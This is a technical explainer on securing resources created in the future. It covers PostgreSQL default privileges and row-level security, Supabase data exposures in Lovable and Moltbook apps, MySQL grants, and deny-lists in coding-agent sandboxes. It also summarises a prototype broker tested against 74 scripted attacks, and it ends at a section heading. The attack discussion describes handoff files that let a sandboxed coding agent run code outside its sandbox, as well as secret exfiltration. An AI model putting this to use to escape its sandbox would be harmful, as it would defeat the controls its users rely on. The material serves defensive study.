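The `db` pod in Ana's cluster runs PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The network policy controls which pods can connect to it, and the database controls what each connection can read or change. Every connection uses a *role*, which works like a user account. Tables are organized into named groups called *schemas*. Developers, and now sometimes coding agents, add tables when they add features to an application.

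### Grants and default privileges

Suppose the shop's tables are in a schema named `shop`, and Ana wants a reporting tool to read all of them. The tool connects with the role `reporting`, so she runs two commands:

```
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA shop TO reporting;
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES IN SCHEMA shop
  GRANT SELECT ON TABLES TO reporting;
```

The first command is a snapshot rule. When it runs, PostgreSQL looks up the tables in `shop` and adds `reporting` to the access list of each one. `ALL TABLES` also includes views (saved queries that programs can read like tables), according to Crunchy Data's *GRANT*, but it does not include a table created a minute later. The second command is a creation rule, which applies only to objects created later, according to PostgreSQL's *ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES*. Ana needs both commands, just as she needed two kinds of `setfacl` entry for her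 files.

The creation rule also depends on who creates the table. PostgreSQL stores default privileges separately for each creating role, and because Ana didn't name a role, it stored these defaults for hers. Suppose her coding agent has its own database role, `agent`, with permission to create tables in `shop`, and it creates `shop.refunds` while adding a refunds feature. PostgreSQL has no defaults stored for `agent`, so it gives rights only to the table's owner, `agent`, and the reporting tool can't read the table.

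| Command | Existing tables | New table created by Ana | New table created by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GRANT ... ON ALL TABLES` | Yes | No | No |
| `ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES`, run by Ana | No | Yes | No |
| `ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE agent` | No | No | Yes |

Making the agent a member of a `developers` role with the right default privileges doesn't help. When a role creates an object, PostgreSQL applies only the current role's defaults, not those of roles it belongs to, according to begriffs' *ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual page. The agent would have to run `SET ROLE developers` before creating the table.

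Many administrators have misunderstood the `FOR ROLE` clause of PostgreSQL's `ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES` command. The manual used to describe the role in this clause only as an existing role of which the current role is a member. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, calls the clause a frequent cause of confusion, and a user asked for clearer wording in *Version 14/15 documentation Section "Alter Default Privileges"* (Burns). The version 17.5 manual includes the explanation that the command changes the defaults for objects that the named role creates.

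In the refunds example the mistake is harmless, because the reporting tool shows an error and Ana fixes it. The same mistake is more dangerous when she wants to remove access. Suppose an earlier administrator set defaults for both roles that let a public website read every new table. Ana revokes the default, but only for her own role. Her new tables are then private, but the website can still read any new table the agent creates, and no error alerts her. A revocation limited to one schema also can't cancel a default that applies to the whole database, according to the newer PostgreSQL manual. Ana can list the stored defaults, with the creating role for each, by running `\ddp` in PostgreSQL's command-line client.

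### Row-level security

A grant covers a whole table, but a customer of the shop should see only their own orders. *Row-level security* adds rules, called policies, about which rows a role may see or change. For reading, the check is roughly:

return row *r* of table *t* if the role may read *t*, and either row-level security is off for *t* or a policy on *t* accepts *r*

Row-level security is off on a new table, so any role with permission to read the table can read every row. Once row-level security is on, ordinary roles get no rows until a policy allows some. Superusers and, by default, the table's owner are exempt. Kubernetes pods are also open by default, accepting all traffic until a network policy selects them.

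A new view can also expose rows that the policies on its tables would hide. By default, a view reads its tables with the rights of the view's owner. If the owner of `orders` creates a view of it, anyone who may read the view can see every customer's orders, regardless of the policies on `orders`. PostgreSQL 15 added the `security_invoker` option, which makes a view use the reader's rights instead.

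A forgotten policy may do little harm in a traditional web application, because the browser sends requests to a server program and only that program queries the database. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, also offers a Data API that lets code in the browser query tables directly. The browser identifies the project with an intentionally public key, which anyone can find in the page's source, and a visitor who hasn't logged in gets the role `anon`. Only grants and row-level security then protect the data.

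Until 2026, Supabase's default privileges let the `anon` role read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the `public` schema. Anyone on the internet could therefore read and change the data in a new table until someone turned on row-level security for it.

### Applications built with Lovable

Lovable is a service that builds web applications from a user's description and often stores their data in Supabase. In March 2025, Matt Palmer found that a site built with it would return the whole `users` table, including about 500 email addresses, to a visitor who changed one request. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then tested 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). Their script opened each home page, recorded its requests to outside services, and repeated them with changes to ask for all the data. It found 303 inadequately protected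 web addresses in 170 projects, or 10.3% of those tested. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services.

The script didn't log in or look beyond the home pages, so it probably missed some open tables. But three of the six example addresses that Palmer lists belong to functions that return access keys or tokens, not to tables. Row-level security on a table doesn't stop a function from returning a key, so the problems at the 303 addresses probably don't all have the same cause.

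Lovable confirmed receipt of the report on 24 March and added a security scan to its product a month later. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether a table had a policy, not whether the policy was correct. Palmer tested the first site again in May. Its data was now in another table, where row-level security seemed to work for logged-in users, but a request without a login could still read everything and add a record marked as paid.

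Palmer published the flaw on 29 May. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), while *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), marks it as disputed. Lovable objects that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data" of their application. Palmer and Low worked for a competitor, Replit, which Palmer disclosed in the first email to Lovable. Neither Lovable's objection nor their employment contradicts the scan results. Lovable also admitted that its security was not yet where it wanted it to be, according to Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*.

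The argument about responsibility is weak when the product itself writes the commands that create the tables and its customers may never have heard of row-level security. It would be reasonable for a database that an engineer sets up by hand.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and its founder said that AI had written all of its code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that its researchers found the site's Supabase key on 31 January 2026. The key was meant to be public, but the tables had no row-level security, so the researchers could read and change everything in them. They counted about 4.75 million exposed records, including access tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other companies' services.

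Moltbook's maintainer responded within hours but closed the tables in groups:

| Time (UTC) | What the maintainer closed | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January, 23:29 | `agents`, `owners`, `site_admins` | Private messages, notifications and votes, among others |
| 1 February, 00:13 | `agent_messages`, `notifications`, `votes`, `follows` | Changing other people's posts |
| 00:44 | Changes by visitors | `observers`, `identity_verifications`, `developer_apps` |
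| 01:00 | All remaining tables | Nothing that Wiz reported |

The `observers` table held 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up for a product that Moltbook hadn't launched yet. Wiz calls the table new, and the first three fixes missed it. In PostgreSQL, developers have to turn on row-level security separately for each table, including every table they add later. Wiz traces the whole problem to a single configuration setting, which understates that work.

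### Larger counts

Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that these were not isolated cases. According to Antipov's *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (2026), the security company UpGuard looked for a readable `users` table on sites that appeared to use Supabase. The German company Crissy Field studied Lovable projects in a public web archive, according to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026).

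| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | About 300,000 domains | 16,326 databases with readable tables, more than half with signs of personal data |
| Crissy Field | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 24,664 sent database entries without a login, 7,403 of them with email addresses |

Not all of the 24,664 are leaks, since a shop has to show its products to visitors who haven't logged in. The 7,403 projects with email addresses are more worrying, although some of the addresses may be public contacts. UpGuard mostly judged by table and column names, but it examined several databases more closely and found real personal data. One belonged to a service for creators of adult content and contained records on 65,467 users. The results don't show how many of the open tables were added after a developer last checked the database.

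### Supabase's new defaults

On 28 April 2026, Supabase announced that the Data API would stop reaching new tables automatically. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) explains that a person used to review each change to a database and turn on row-level security. Agents and scripts now create tables as well, and often "do not have a human reviewing the diff".

Supabase let developers choose the new behaviour for new projects from 28 April and began making it the default for those projects on 30 May. It scheduled the switch for existing projects for 30 October, and that switch has happened, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*.

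This uses the same mechanism as the reporting example, but to remove rights instead of granting them. An `ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES` command for the role `postgres` revokes the rights that `anon` and the Data API's two other roles used to get on each new table in `public`.

A new table now needs an explicit grant before the Data API can use it. This is much better than relying on Supabase's dashboard, which turns on row-level security for tables that people create there but can miss those created by migrations (scripts that change a database's structure) and agents. The new default holds only if the tool that creates the table connects as `postgres`, although Supabase says it holds however the table is created. The command that revokes the old defaults for `postgres` doesn't cover other roles' tables. On self-hosted installations, the dashboard used a different role, `supabase_admin`, until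 June, according to Supabase's *Changelog*, so the command would not have covered tables that people created there.

The change breaks migrations that create a table and rely on the application being able to reach it. A project can run normally for months and then fail the first time somebody adds a table. Supabase's local development tool kept the old default until 10 June (Coveralls, *feat(api): flip auto_expose_new_tables default to false*, 2026), so for a short time a new table could work on a developer's laptop and then fail in a new cloud project.

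Restoring the old defaults doesn't affect tables created while the change was in effect, so Supabase's instructions for undoing it also grant access to all tables. Developers then have to revoke access to the private ones. Granting access only to the tables that need it is safer because it never exposes the others.

The new default leaves several things open:

- Existing tables keep their old grants, so the change would not by itself have closed any of the tables in the Lovable or Moltbook cases.
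- Other schemas that a project exposes through the Data API keep their old defaults.
- The commands in Supabase's notice don't cover functions. PostgreSQL lets every role run a new function unless somebody changes that, and a revocation limited to `public` can't cancel this database-wide default.

The error message for a missing grant creates a further risk. The API returns the exact command that would add the grant, for example `GRANT SELECT ON public.your_table TO anon`, which Supabase presents as a way for agents to correct themselves. But an agent trying to clear the error can run that command without turning on row-level security, which makes every row public again. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the policies as a unit, but PostgreSQL doesn't enforce that.

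An administrator can enforce part of a security policy on new tables with an *event trigger*, code that PostgreSQL runs whenever somebody uses a certain kind of command. A trigger that turns on row-level security whenever a table is created covers tables from every role. It runs in the same transaction that creates the table, so other users never see the table unprotected, whereas pods can start before a generated network policy takes effect. The trigger has to include `CREATE TABLE AS` and `SELECT INTO`, which also create tables.

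### Rights that outlive a table in MySQL

MySQL attaches rights to a table's name. Ana can grant rights on `shop.refunds` before the table exists, as long as they include the right to create it. The rights apply whether Ana, the agent or someone else creates the table, so this name rule avoids the problem with default privileges.

However, MySQL keeps these rights when somebody deletes the table. Suppose Ana lets a contractor read `shop.export`, a list of product prices, and deletes the table in June when the contract ends. In November the agent creates a new `shop.export` to send customers' addresses to a delivery company. If the contractor's account still exists, it can read the addresses immediately.

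| What happens | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|
| Ana grants rights on a missing table | Error | Works if the rights include creating the table |
| Somebody deletes and recreates the table | Old rights disappear, and the creator's defaults apply | Old rights apply to the new table |
| Somebody renames the table | Rights move with the table | Rights stay with the old name |

MySQL's behaviour is convenient when a developer builds an improved copy of a table and swaps it in under the old name, because every program keeps its access. In PostgreSQL, the developer has to repeat the grants on the copy or the programs fail. PostgreSQL's way seems safer where agents create tables, because a missing right causes an error and a leftover one doesn't. MySQL administrators can reduce the risk by revoking rights whenever they delete a table. They can also regularly check `mysql.tables_priv`, which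 stores rights on individual tables, for entries whose tables no longer exist.

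## Whether the dangerous files can be listed in advance

PostgreSQL keeps a catalogue of its tables, so Ana can look up which ones still lack row-level security. Her laptop has no catalogue of the files that programs outside the agent's sandbox will act on, so somebody has to list them by hand. Engineers disagree about whether such a list can be good enough.

Masks and name rules depend on a list of the dangerous files. They work if trusted programs take instructions from a small, stable set of files with predictable names. If the list is long or keeps growing, it makes more sense to restrict where the agent can create files, or to review its changes before anything uses them.

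Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, part of a guide for people who build agent software, recommends the maintained list of mandatory deny paths in Anthropic's sandbox runtime because developers who write their own sandboxes "routinely forget shell startup files, version-control hooks, or IDE configuration". This is a good reason to share one list instead of writing many, but it doesn't show that the shared list is complete. Zed's announcement of its own sandbox gives several examples of files that could run outside the sandbox and calls the list "almost endless".

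Each side is right about some files. An agent fixing a bug rarely needs to write `.vscode/tasks.json`, so blocking that write seldom interferes with its work. But the agent must write source code, tests and build scripts, and Ana runs those with her full authority too. Compiling a Rust project runs a file named `build.rs`, and the editor's code analyser can build and run new procedural macros (code that generates other code) without Ana starting anything. Putting source files on a deny-list would stop the agent's work. The two sides still disagree about whether a list can cover configuration files and other files that the agent seldom needs to write.

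### Three products' lists

The table compares the project files that three products protect by default, according to Anthropic, OpenAI and Zed. Claude Code's list builds on the sandbox runtime's.

| Files in the project | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git's data | `hooks` and `config` inside `.git` | All of `.git`, and the real git directory if `.git` is a file pointing to it | All of `.git`, and the data of linked worktrees (extra working folders for one repository) |
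| Agent settings | `.mcp.json`, and the settings, skills, hooks and similar files in `.claude` | `.codex` and `.agents` | None |
| Editor settings | `.vscode` and `.idea` | None | None |
| Shell startup files | `.bashrc`, `.zshrc` and others | None | None |
| Files that turn the top folder into a git repository | `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs` | None | None |
| Python virtual environments | None | None | None |

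Claude Code has the longest list and is the only one of the three that protects editor settings. But it protects the least of `.git`, leaving most of the folder writable so that commands such as `git commit` work inside the sandbox. If a future version of git reads commands from another file in `.git`, Codex and Zed will already protect an existing repository, while Anthropic will have to add an entry. But sandboxed commands in Zed can't make commits, because they can't write git's data even if the user wants to allow it.

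Claude Code and Codex each protect their own settings but not the other's. If Ana uses both agents in `project`, she should add `.claude` to her Codex rules and `.codex` to the `denyWrite` setting in Claude Code. Codex users also have to add other tools' folders themselves. An example profile from OpenAI makes `.devcontainer`, which configures development containers, read-only.

Zed doesn't let agents request access to `.git` because they could write hooks there that run outside the sandbox. The same argument applies to several files that Zed leaves open. According to its documentation, an agent can create a submodule, a repository nested inside the project, and control all of its git data. Some shell prompts run git every time they appear, so Ana might not have to type a git command. No list can be complete, but that is a weak reason to stop at one entry, since each further entry blocks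 a known danger.

### How the lists have grown

Codex's list of protected paths began with *feat*, an early code change in which Bolin made an existing `.git` directory read-only on macOS. Bolin noted that a later change should handle `.git` when it is a file pointing elsewhere. In January 2026 OpenAI added read-only mounts on Linux for git's data and Codex's settings. Two months later rreichel3-oai, in *Protect first-time project .codex creation across Linux and macOS sandboxes*, extended the protection to a `.codex` folder that doesn't exist yet. By late April the list also included `.agents`.

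That is three names in all, and much of the work went into covering cases the developers had missed for names already on the list. Counting entries therefore underestimates the effort of maintaining a list. It also overestimates the protection, because a listed folder can still be unprotected on one operating system or before it exists.

Anthropic's list of protected files has grown mostly as its product has gained features. In late 2025, the sandbox runtime's list covered shell startup files, git configuration and editor folders. By October 2026, Claude Code also protected `.claude/workflows` and `.claude/scheduled_tasks.json`, which Claude Code can run on its own. When Anthropic adds a feature that runs a file, it can add the file to the list in the same release. But it doesn't control when git, Python or an editor gains such a feature, and may learn of it only from a security report.

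On Linux, a long list also interferes with ordinary work because each missing path needs a placeholder. n01e0 proposed leaving missing paths on the built-in list unprotected because the placeholders made missing folders appear to exist. Name rules on macOS don't have this side effect, so developers have less reason to keep the list short on that system.

### Folders recognised by their contents

Some tools recognize a folder by its contents rather than its name. Git looks for `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs`, so a repository's folder can have any name. Editors look for certain files to find a Python *virtual environment*, a folder with its own interpreter and packages, and may then run that interpreter. A rule for `.venv`, a common name for such a folder, doesn't cover an environment in `tools-old`.

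For these tools, Commey protects the file that makes the folder active, wherever it is. The rule `**/HEAD` covers repositories, since git doesn't recognize a folder as a repository without that file. The rules `**/pyvenv.cfg` and `**/bin/python*` cover virtual environments. These rules apply to folders with any name, including ones that don't exist yet.

Masks can't enforce such a rule. Bubblewrap would have to put a placeholder named `HEAD` in every folder of the project before each command, and any folder created while the command ran would still have none. This may be why Claude Code protects `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs` only at the top of the working directory. Protecting these names everywhere would also block legitimate work, such as a build that creates a nested repository by downloading a dependency with git.

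Protecting the active file still requires knowing how each tool recognises a folder. If an editor starts accepting virtual environments without `pyvenv.cfg`, somebody has to notice and update the rule.

### Names Are Not Objects

Commey's *Names Are Not Objects* (October 2026) gives the most detailed account of a list in use. It mainly argues that many attacks on coding agents succeed because a check approves a name and a later step uses that name to find a different object. The prototype therefore identifies the object a request will affect before deciding whether to allow the request, and checks again when it acts.

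The agent runs in a *cell*, a sandbox that only lets it send signed requests to a broker. The broker checks who sent the request, finds the object, applies the rules, asks a person if necessary, carries out the operation and records the result. If the agent requests to run Python or git, the broker starts the program under a Seatbelt profile made from the same rules.

The 26 default path rules fall into three groups:

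- Reading or writing a likely credential file, such as `.env`, `*.pem` or `.netrc`, needs a person's approval.
- Writing a file that other tools run or obey also needs approval. This group includes shell scripts, `.envrc`, `.gitattributes`, `.gitmodules`, workflows in `.github` that run on a build server, and the folders `.vscode`, `.idea`, `.cursor` and `.claude`. The rules for `HEAD` and virtual environments belong here too.
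- The broker refuses all writes to `.git`, although git itself may write there.

The broker applies the first rule that matches, so an exception for `.env.example` can come before the rule for credentials. If no rule matches, the broker allows the access. This list is broader than any of the three products' lists, but Commey's description of it doesn't mention `.codex` or `.agents`. It also doesn't include `project/settings.json` from the running example, so the agent could create that file unless Ana added a rule.

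#### Paths that do not exist yet

Suppose the agent asks to write `docs/drafts/plan.md`. In the project, `docs` is a symbolic link to a folder named `manual`, and `drafts` doesn't exist. The broker proceeds as follows:

1. It follows the links in the part of the path that exists, which gives `manual`.
2. It adds the missing part, `drafts/plan.md`, exactly as the agent wrote it. It refuses the request if that part contains `..`, which refers to a parent directory.
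3. It checks that the result, `manual/drafts/plan.md`, is inside the project.
4. It compares this path with the rules, ignoring upper and lower case.
5. To write the file, it opens the project folder and goes down one directory at a time, stopping if it meets a symbolic link. It then writes a temporary file and moves it to the final name.

The last step guards against someone replacing a directory with a link after the check. For an existing file, the broker also records the inode number and compares it when reading the file. A missing file has no inode, so a check on its creation has to rely on the directories above it and on the requested name.

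#### Approvals tied to an object

When a request needs approval, the broker shows the reviewer the path it worked out instead of the one the agent sent. The approval is valid only for that agent, tool, request and object. It expires after ten minutes, and the agent can use it only once. For a new file, the broker records that the file doesn't exist. If something creates the file before the agent uses the approval, the approval no longer matches.

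For a commit, the broker also records the current branch and the staged changes, so the agent can't stage something else after the review. When Commey tied approvals only to the exact request, leaving out the object and repository state, two more attacks succeeded.

### Results of the attack tests

Commey wrote 74 scripted attacks and ran them on a Mac against a small Python project with fake secrets. After each one, a program checked whether the attack had achieved its goal, for example by looking for a secret in a server log. Eight of the attacks planted a handoff file. For the git and Python cases, the program then ran `git status` or the planted interpreter outside the sandbox, as a developer would. For editor tasks and agent hooks, it only checked that the harmful file was in place.

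| Set-up | All 74 attacks | The 8 handoff attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 succeeded | 8 succeeded |
| Tool allow-list | 66 succeeded | 8 succeeded |
| Allow-list with a command sandbox | 56 succeeded | 8 succeeded |
| Full prototype | 2 succeeded, 14 held for review, 58 blocked | 5 held for review, 3 blocked |

The two attacks that got past the full prototype sent a disguised secret to a server that the policy allowed, and no rule about files could have prevented that.

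Commey also removed parts of the prototype one at a time. Removing the approval step let the five handoff attacks it had held succeed, and removing the path rules from the Seatbelt profiles let the other three succeed. So in all eight cases, the protection came from both an entry on the list and a mechanism that enforced it.

The tests included replays of ten incidents that researchers published in 2025 and 2026. The allow-list with a command sandbox stopped four of them. The full prototype blocked seven and held the other three for review.

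Two of the eight flaws that Commey found in the prototype involved new names. One let a program rename another folder to a protected name such as `.github`. The Seatbelt profile now prevents programs from creating, renaming or removing any folder named in a restricting rule. The other flaw arose because the broker used the stored spelling for existing parts of a path but the requested spelling for new parts. As a result, a new `.VSCODE` folder didn't match the rule for `.vscode` until Commey made the rules ignore case.

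In both flaws, the dangerous folder was already on the list, so anyone who checked the list against all known handoff files would have found nothing missing.

### What the prototype costs

The prototype failed 3 of the 46 harmless operations and 3 of the 7 workflows, while the two simpler defences completed everything without prompts. The failures had several causes:

- Programs under the broker can't start other programs, which stopped a build.
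- The rules protect the files that define a virtual environment, so the agent couldn't set one up.
- A Python program couldn't read the project's `.env` file, because programs have no way to ask for approval.
- The broker refuses `git commit -a`, which can add changes that the reviewer hasn't seen.

The second and third failures come from the list itself. Many Python developers create a virtual environment at the start of a project, so the rule blocks a routine step. The rule for shell scripts could be just as inconvenient in a project with many of them.

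A longer list of path rules should add little to the time each request takes. A request that does no work had a median latency of 4.0 milliseconds, of which authentication took about 3.6.

### How far the evidence goes

The results support the modest claim that a list of 26 rules, enforced at every access, can stop or hold the handoff attacks that researchers had published by autumn 2026. This is valuable because the command sandbox in the same test stopped none of the eight attacks.

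The tests are much weaker evidence about files that nobody has thought of. Commey wrote both the rules and the attacks, so it isn't surprising that every planted file was on the list. Even the replayed incidents are a weak test of prediction, because Commey could read about them before writing the rules. Commey acknowledges that the list covers only known tools, and that no rule can identify harmful changes to tests or to Makefiles, which contain build commands.

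The study also has only one author and covers one operating system and one small project. Scripts carried out the attacks instead of a working agent, and nobody tested whether reviewers would refuse the 14 held requests. A Linux version would need another way to enforce the rules, since Landlock can't block matching files inside a folder it allows access to. The prototype probably has a smaller lead over Claude Code, which protects some of the same files, than over the command sandbox in the table.

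### A test that could settle the question

A better test would separate writing the list from finding the dangerous files. In the simplest version, which needs no new software, researchers could freeze each product's list, wait a year, and count how many newly disclosed handoff files the frozen lists covered. Pillar Security's reports on four agents, which The Next Web covered in July 2026, would have been a good test for lists frozen that January.

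Published attacks are a small sample, and researchers may look hardest where the lists of dangerous files are weakest. A larger study could record the project files that editors, git and other trusted programs open on many developers' machines. Most would be harmless, so the researchers would have to change each kind of file in a test environment and see whether the change could start a program or loosen a restriction.

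Let *H* be the kinds of configuration file that can do this at the end of the year, and *L* the kinds that the frozen list covers. The share the list misses is:

missed share = number of kinds in *H* but not in *L* ÷ number of kinds in *H*

Source code and build scripts should stay out of *H*, because both sides agree that a deny-list can't handle them. The researchers should calculate the share on both the first day and the last. A low share on both days would favour masks and name rules. A share that starts low and rises would mean lists work only with constant maintenance, and a high share on the first day would favour restricting creation or reviewing every new file. The researchers would also have to count the legitimate writes each list blocks, because a list that blocked every write would miss nothing.

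## Whether a policy can be shown to cover future resources

Even with a complete list of dangerous files, Ana would want to know whether her policy will protect them whatever happens later. She can test it on today's files, but the agent may create thousands more, and other people and programs will keep changing permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no general method can answer this kind of question for every system. Methods exist for narrower classes of policy, and one in daily use usually takes a fraction of a second.

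### The access matrix

Harrison and colleagues describe a system's permissions as a table called an *access matrix*. Each row is a *subject*, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an *object*, such as a file. (Subjects are also objects, since one program can have rights over another.) Each cell lists the rights that the subject has to the object. Six primitive operations can change the matrix:

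- enter a right into a cell, or delete one from it
- create a subject, or destroy one
- create an object, or destroy one

A new object's column is empty, so nobody has any rights to it until another operation enters some. Users and programs can't run these operations directly. They use *commands*, each of which checks that certain rights are present and then runs a fixed series of operations. For example, this command creates a file and shares it:

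```
command create_file(maker, other, folder, file)
  if write in (maker, folder) then
    create object file
    enter own into (maker, file)
    enter read into (other, file)
end
```

Suppose Ana and the agent can both write to `project`, and Ana uses the command to create `.env` there, with the agent as `other`. The matrix has two rows, and the last three columns show the new cells after each operation:

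| Subject | `project` | `.env` after `create object` | `.env` after `enter own` | `.env` after `enter read` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | write | none | own | own |
| Agent | write | none | none | read |

The *safety question* is whether a given right can ever spread. A starting matrix is *unsafe* for a right if some sequence of commands ends by entering that right into a cell that didn't contain it immediately before. The matrix above is unsafe for `read`, because one command is enough.

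That isn't necessarily a problem, since people share files on purpose. Ana can get a useful answer by removing the subjects she trusts, including herself, from the matrix and asking whether the remaining subjects can still spread the right. The model doesn't cover file contents, so it can show whether the agent could ever gain write access to Ana's `settings.json`, but not whether the contents are harmful.

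### How new objects make the question undecidable

The proof uses a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. At each step the machine is in one of a fixed number of states. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will eventually reach a given state.

Harrison and colleagues show that an access matrix can simulate any Turing machine. Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the next one. Each subject has a right to itself that represents the symbol in its cell, and the subject for the cell being read also has a right to itself that represents the machine's state. A right named `end` marks the last cell so far.

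Suppose the machine is in state `q` at the last cell and reads `X`. Its instructions are to write `Y`, move right and change to state `p`. One command makes all these changes:

| Subject | Rights before the move | Rights after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `W` to itself, `own` to subject 2 | Unchanged |
| 2 | `X`, `q` and `end` to itself | `Y` to itself, `own` to subject 3 |
| 3 | Does not exist | `blank`, `p` and `end` to itself |

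Whenever the Turing machine runs out of tape, the command creates another subject, so resources created later serve as the endless tape. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A method that decided safety for every matrix would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

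Despite this result, people can still prove that particular policies are safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming-language grammars, where no algorithm can detect every ambiguity but designers can still write a grammar and prove it unambiguous. The result rules out a single tool that would accept any set of commands and always give Ana a correct answer.

### What becomes decidable under restrictions

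The table lists some restricted versions of the model. The two cases without deletion come from later work that *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) summarises.

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide safety? | What a real system would have to give up |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Nothing |
| One primitive operation per command | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete | Giving anyone rights to a file in the step that creates it |
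| No creation | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete | All later resources |
| No deletion, and each command checks at most one cell | Yes | Revoking rights, and rules that depend on two rights at once |
| No deletion, and commands may check two cells | No | Revoking rights |

Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take exponential time in the worst case, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. But the NP-completeness result applies when the commands are part of the input. For one fixed set of commands, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

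The main problem is that a command restricted to one operation could create a file but not also make anyone its owner, so nothing would connect the file to its creator. Sandhu calls creation in such a system "essentially useless". Removing creation leaves a finite number of possible matrices, which a program could in principle search, but it also removes the files Ana is asking about. A real disk also limits the number of files, and Harrison and colleagues point out that such a limit makes the question decidable without making it easy.

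### Corrections to the 1976 paper

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman paper. The first is in the proof for commands with one operation, which assumes that deletions can be ignored. Suppose a subject starts with a right, and the only two commands delete that right and enter it again. Losing and regaining the right counts as a leak under the 1976 definition, but there is no leak without the deletion. They repaired the proof, and the problem is still NP-complete.

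They also suggest comparing each cell with the *starting* matrix, so that regaining an old right doesn't count as a leak. This seems closer to what Ana wants to know. The original proof is correct under this definition, but the general question is still undecidable.

The second error concerns questions about one particular object, such as whether anyone can gain write access to `settings.json`. The 1976 paper marks that object with a special right at the start and adds a command that checks for the mark. Tripunitara and Li list five flaws in this method. Two of them give it the same weakness as a snapshot rule, because an object that doesn't exist yet can't carry the mark, and an object that is destroyed and recreated loses it. Their practical example is a configuration file, which many programs create if it doesn't exist.

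Tripunitara and Li then prove that the question about a particular object is undecidable too. In their proof, they consider each existing object but only one missing object, because all missing objects behave alike in the model. Missing files in Ana's project behave differently depending on their names, since a new `settings.json` can start commands and a new `notes.txt` can't. A proof about her policy therefore has to take names into account.

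### Take-grant

The *take-grant model* allows unlimited creation and still gives a quick answer. It represents subjects and objects as points in a graph, with labelled arrows for rights. According to Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, only four rules can change the rights:

- *Take*: a subject with the `take` right over something can copy any right that it holds.
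- *Grant*: a subject with the `grant` right over something can give it any right that the subject holds.
- *Create*: a subject can create something new and have any rights to it.
- *Remove*: a subject can give up its own rights.

The rules can have surprising results. Suppose a helper program can read `.env` and has the `take` right over the agent. The agent has no rights over the helper, so the `.env` file looks safe, but the two can still pass the right to the agent:

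1. The agent creates an object, `box`, with `take` and `grant` rights to it.
2. The helper takes the `grant` right to `box` from the agent.
3. The helper grants `box` its right to read `.env`.
4. The agent takes that right from `box`.

The new object made possible a transfer that the existing rights didn't allow directly. But new objects can't connect unconnected parts of the graph, because each is attached only to its creator. An algorithm can therefore ignore creation and examine the starting graph. The agent can get a right to an existing file only if someone already has that right and a suitable chain of `take` and `grant` rights connects that holder to the agent. Checking this takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

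Bishop describes each take-grant rule as having one operation, but the create rule both makes an object and gives out rights to it. Sandhu is therefore correct that take-grant falls outside the cases shown to be decidable in 1976.

The take-grant model suits systems in which rights pass from one holder to another, as with object capabilities. It suits Ana's policy less well because it lets every subject create objects at any time, so it can't by itself express a rule that allows new files in `project/src` but not in `project`. A doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, concludes that an extended version of the model can find security flaws in existing systems.

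### Types that may not form a cycle

Sandhu's *typed access matrix* gives each subject and object a permanent type when someone creates it. To analyse a policy, an analyst draws an arrow from type *u* to type *v* if a command that creates a *v* also uses an existing *u*. If users create source files and nothing else, the only arrow goes from `user` to `source`. Safety is decidable if the arrows don't form a cycle and no command deletes anything.

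The algorithm sorts the creating commands so that parents come before children, and applies each command once to every possible combination of parents. It then runs the other commands until the matrix stops changing. If the right hasn't reached the wrong cell by then, it never will. The method works because one new object can stand in for all later objects with the same ancestry. Ana may create any number of source files in `project`, but in this model they all get their rights in the same way, so one is enough for the analysis.

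The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even if nobody creates anything. It can be solved in polynomial time if each command uses at most three subjects and objects in total. The `create_file` command uses four, so Ana would have to split it into several smaller commands. Sandhu proves that commands within this limit can express every policy that larger commands can.

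Banning cycles would rule out common operations on ordinary computers. Making a subfolder uses one folder to create another, so the type `folder` has an arrow to itself, as does the type for agents that can start other agents. Sandhu allows such loops if the child is no more powerful than the parent, but omits the exact condition for lack of space. Preventing an agent from starting a more powerful one is sensible anyway.

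Despite the ban on deletion, the model can handle some policies that allow revocation. If Ana can revoke a right and grant it again, the analysis can ignore the revocation, because the worst case is that she never revokes the right. But the model can't represent a right that expires after a fixed number of uses, such as the single-use approvals in Commey's prototype.

Safety can be decided for some realistic systems without types. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that safety is undecidable wherever owners control access to their own files. They found an algorithm that decides safety for the Graham-Denning scheme, an older set of rules for such systems, and its running time grows with the cube of the input size.

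### Checking every possible name with a solver

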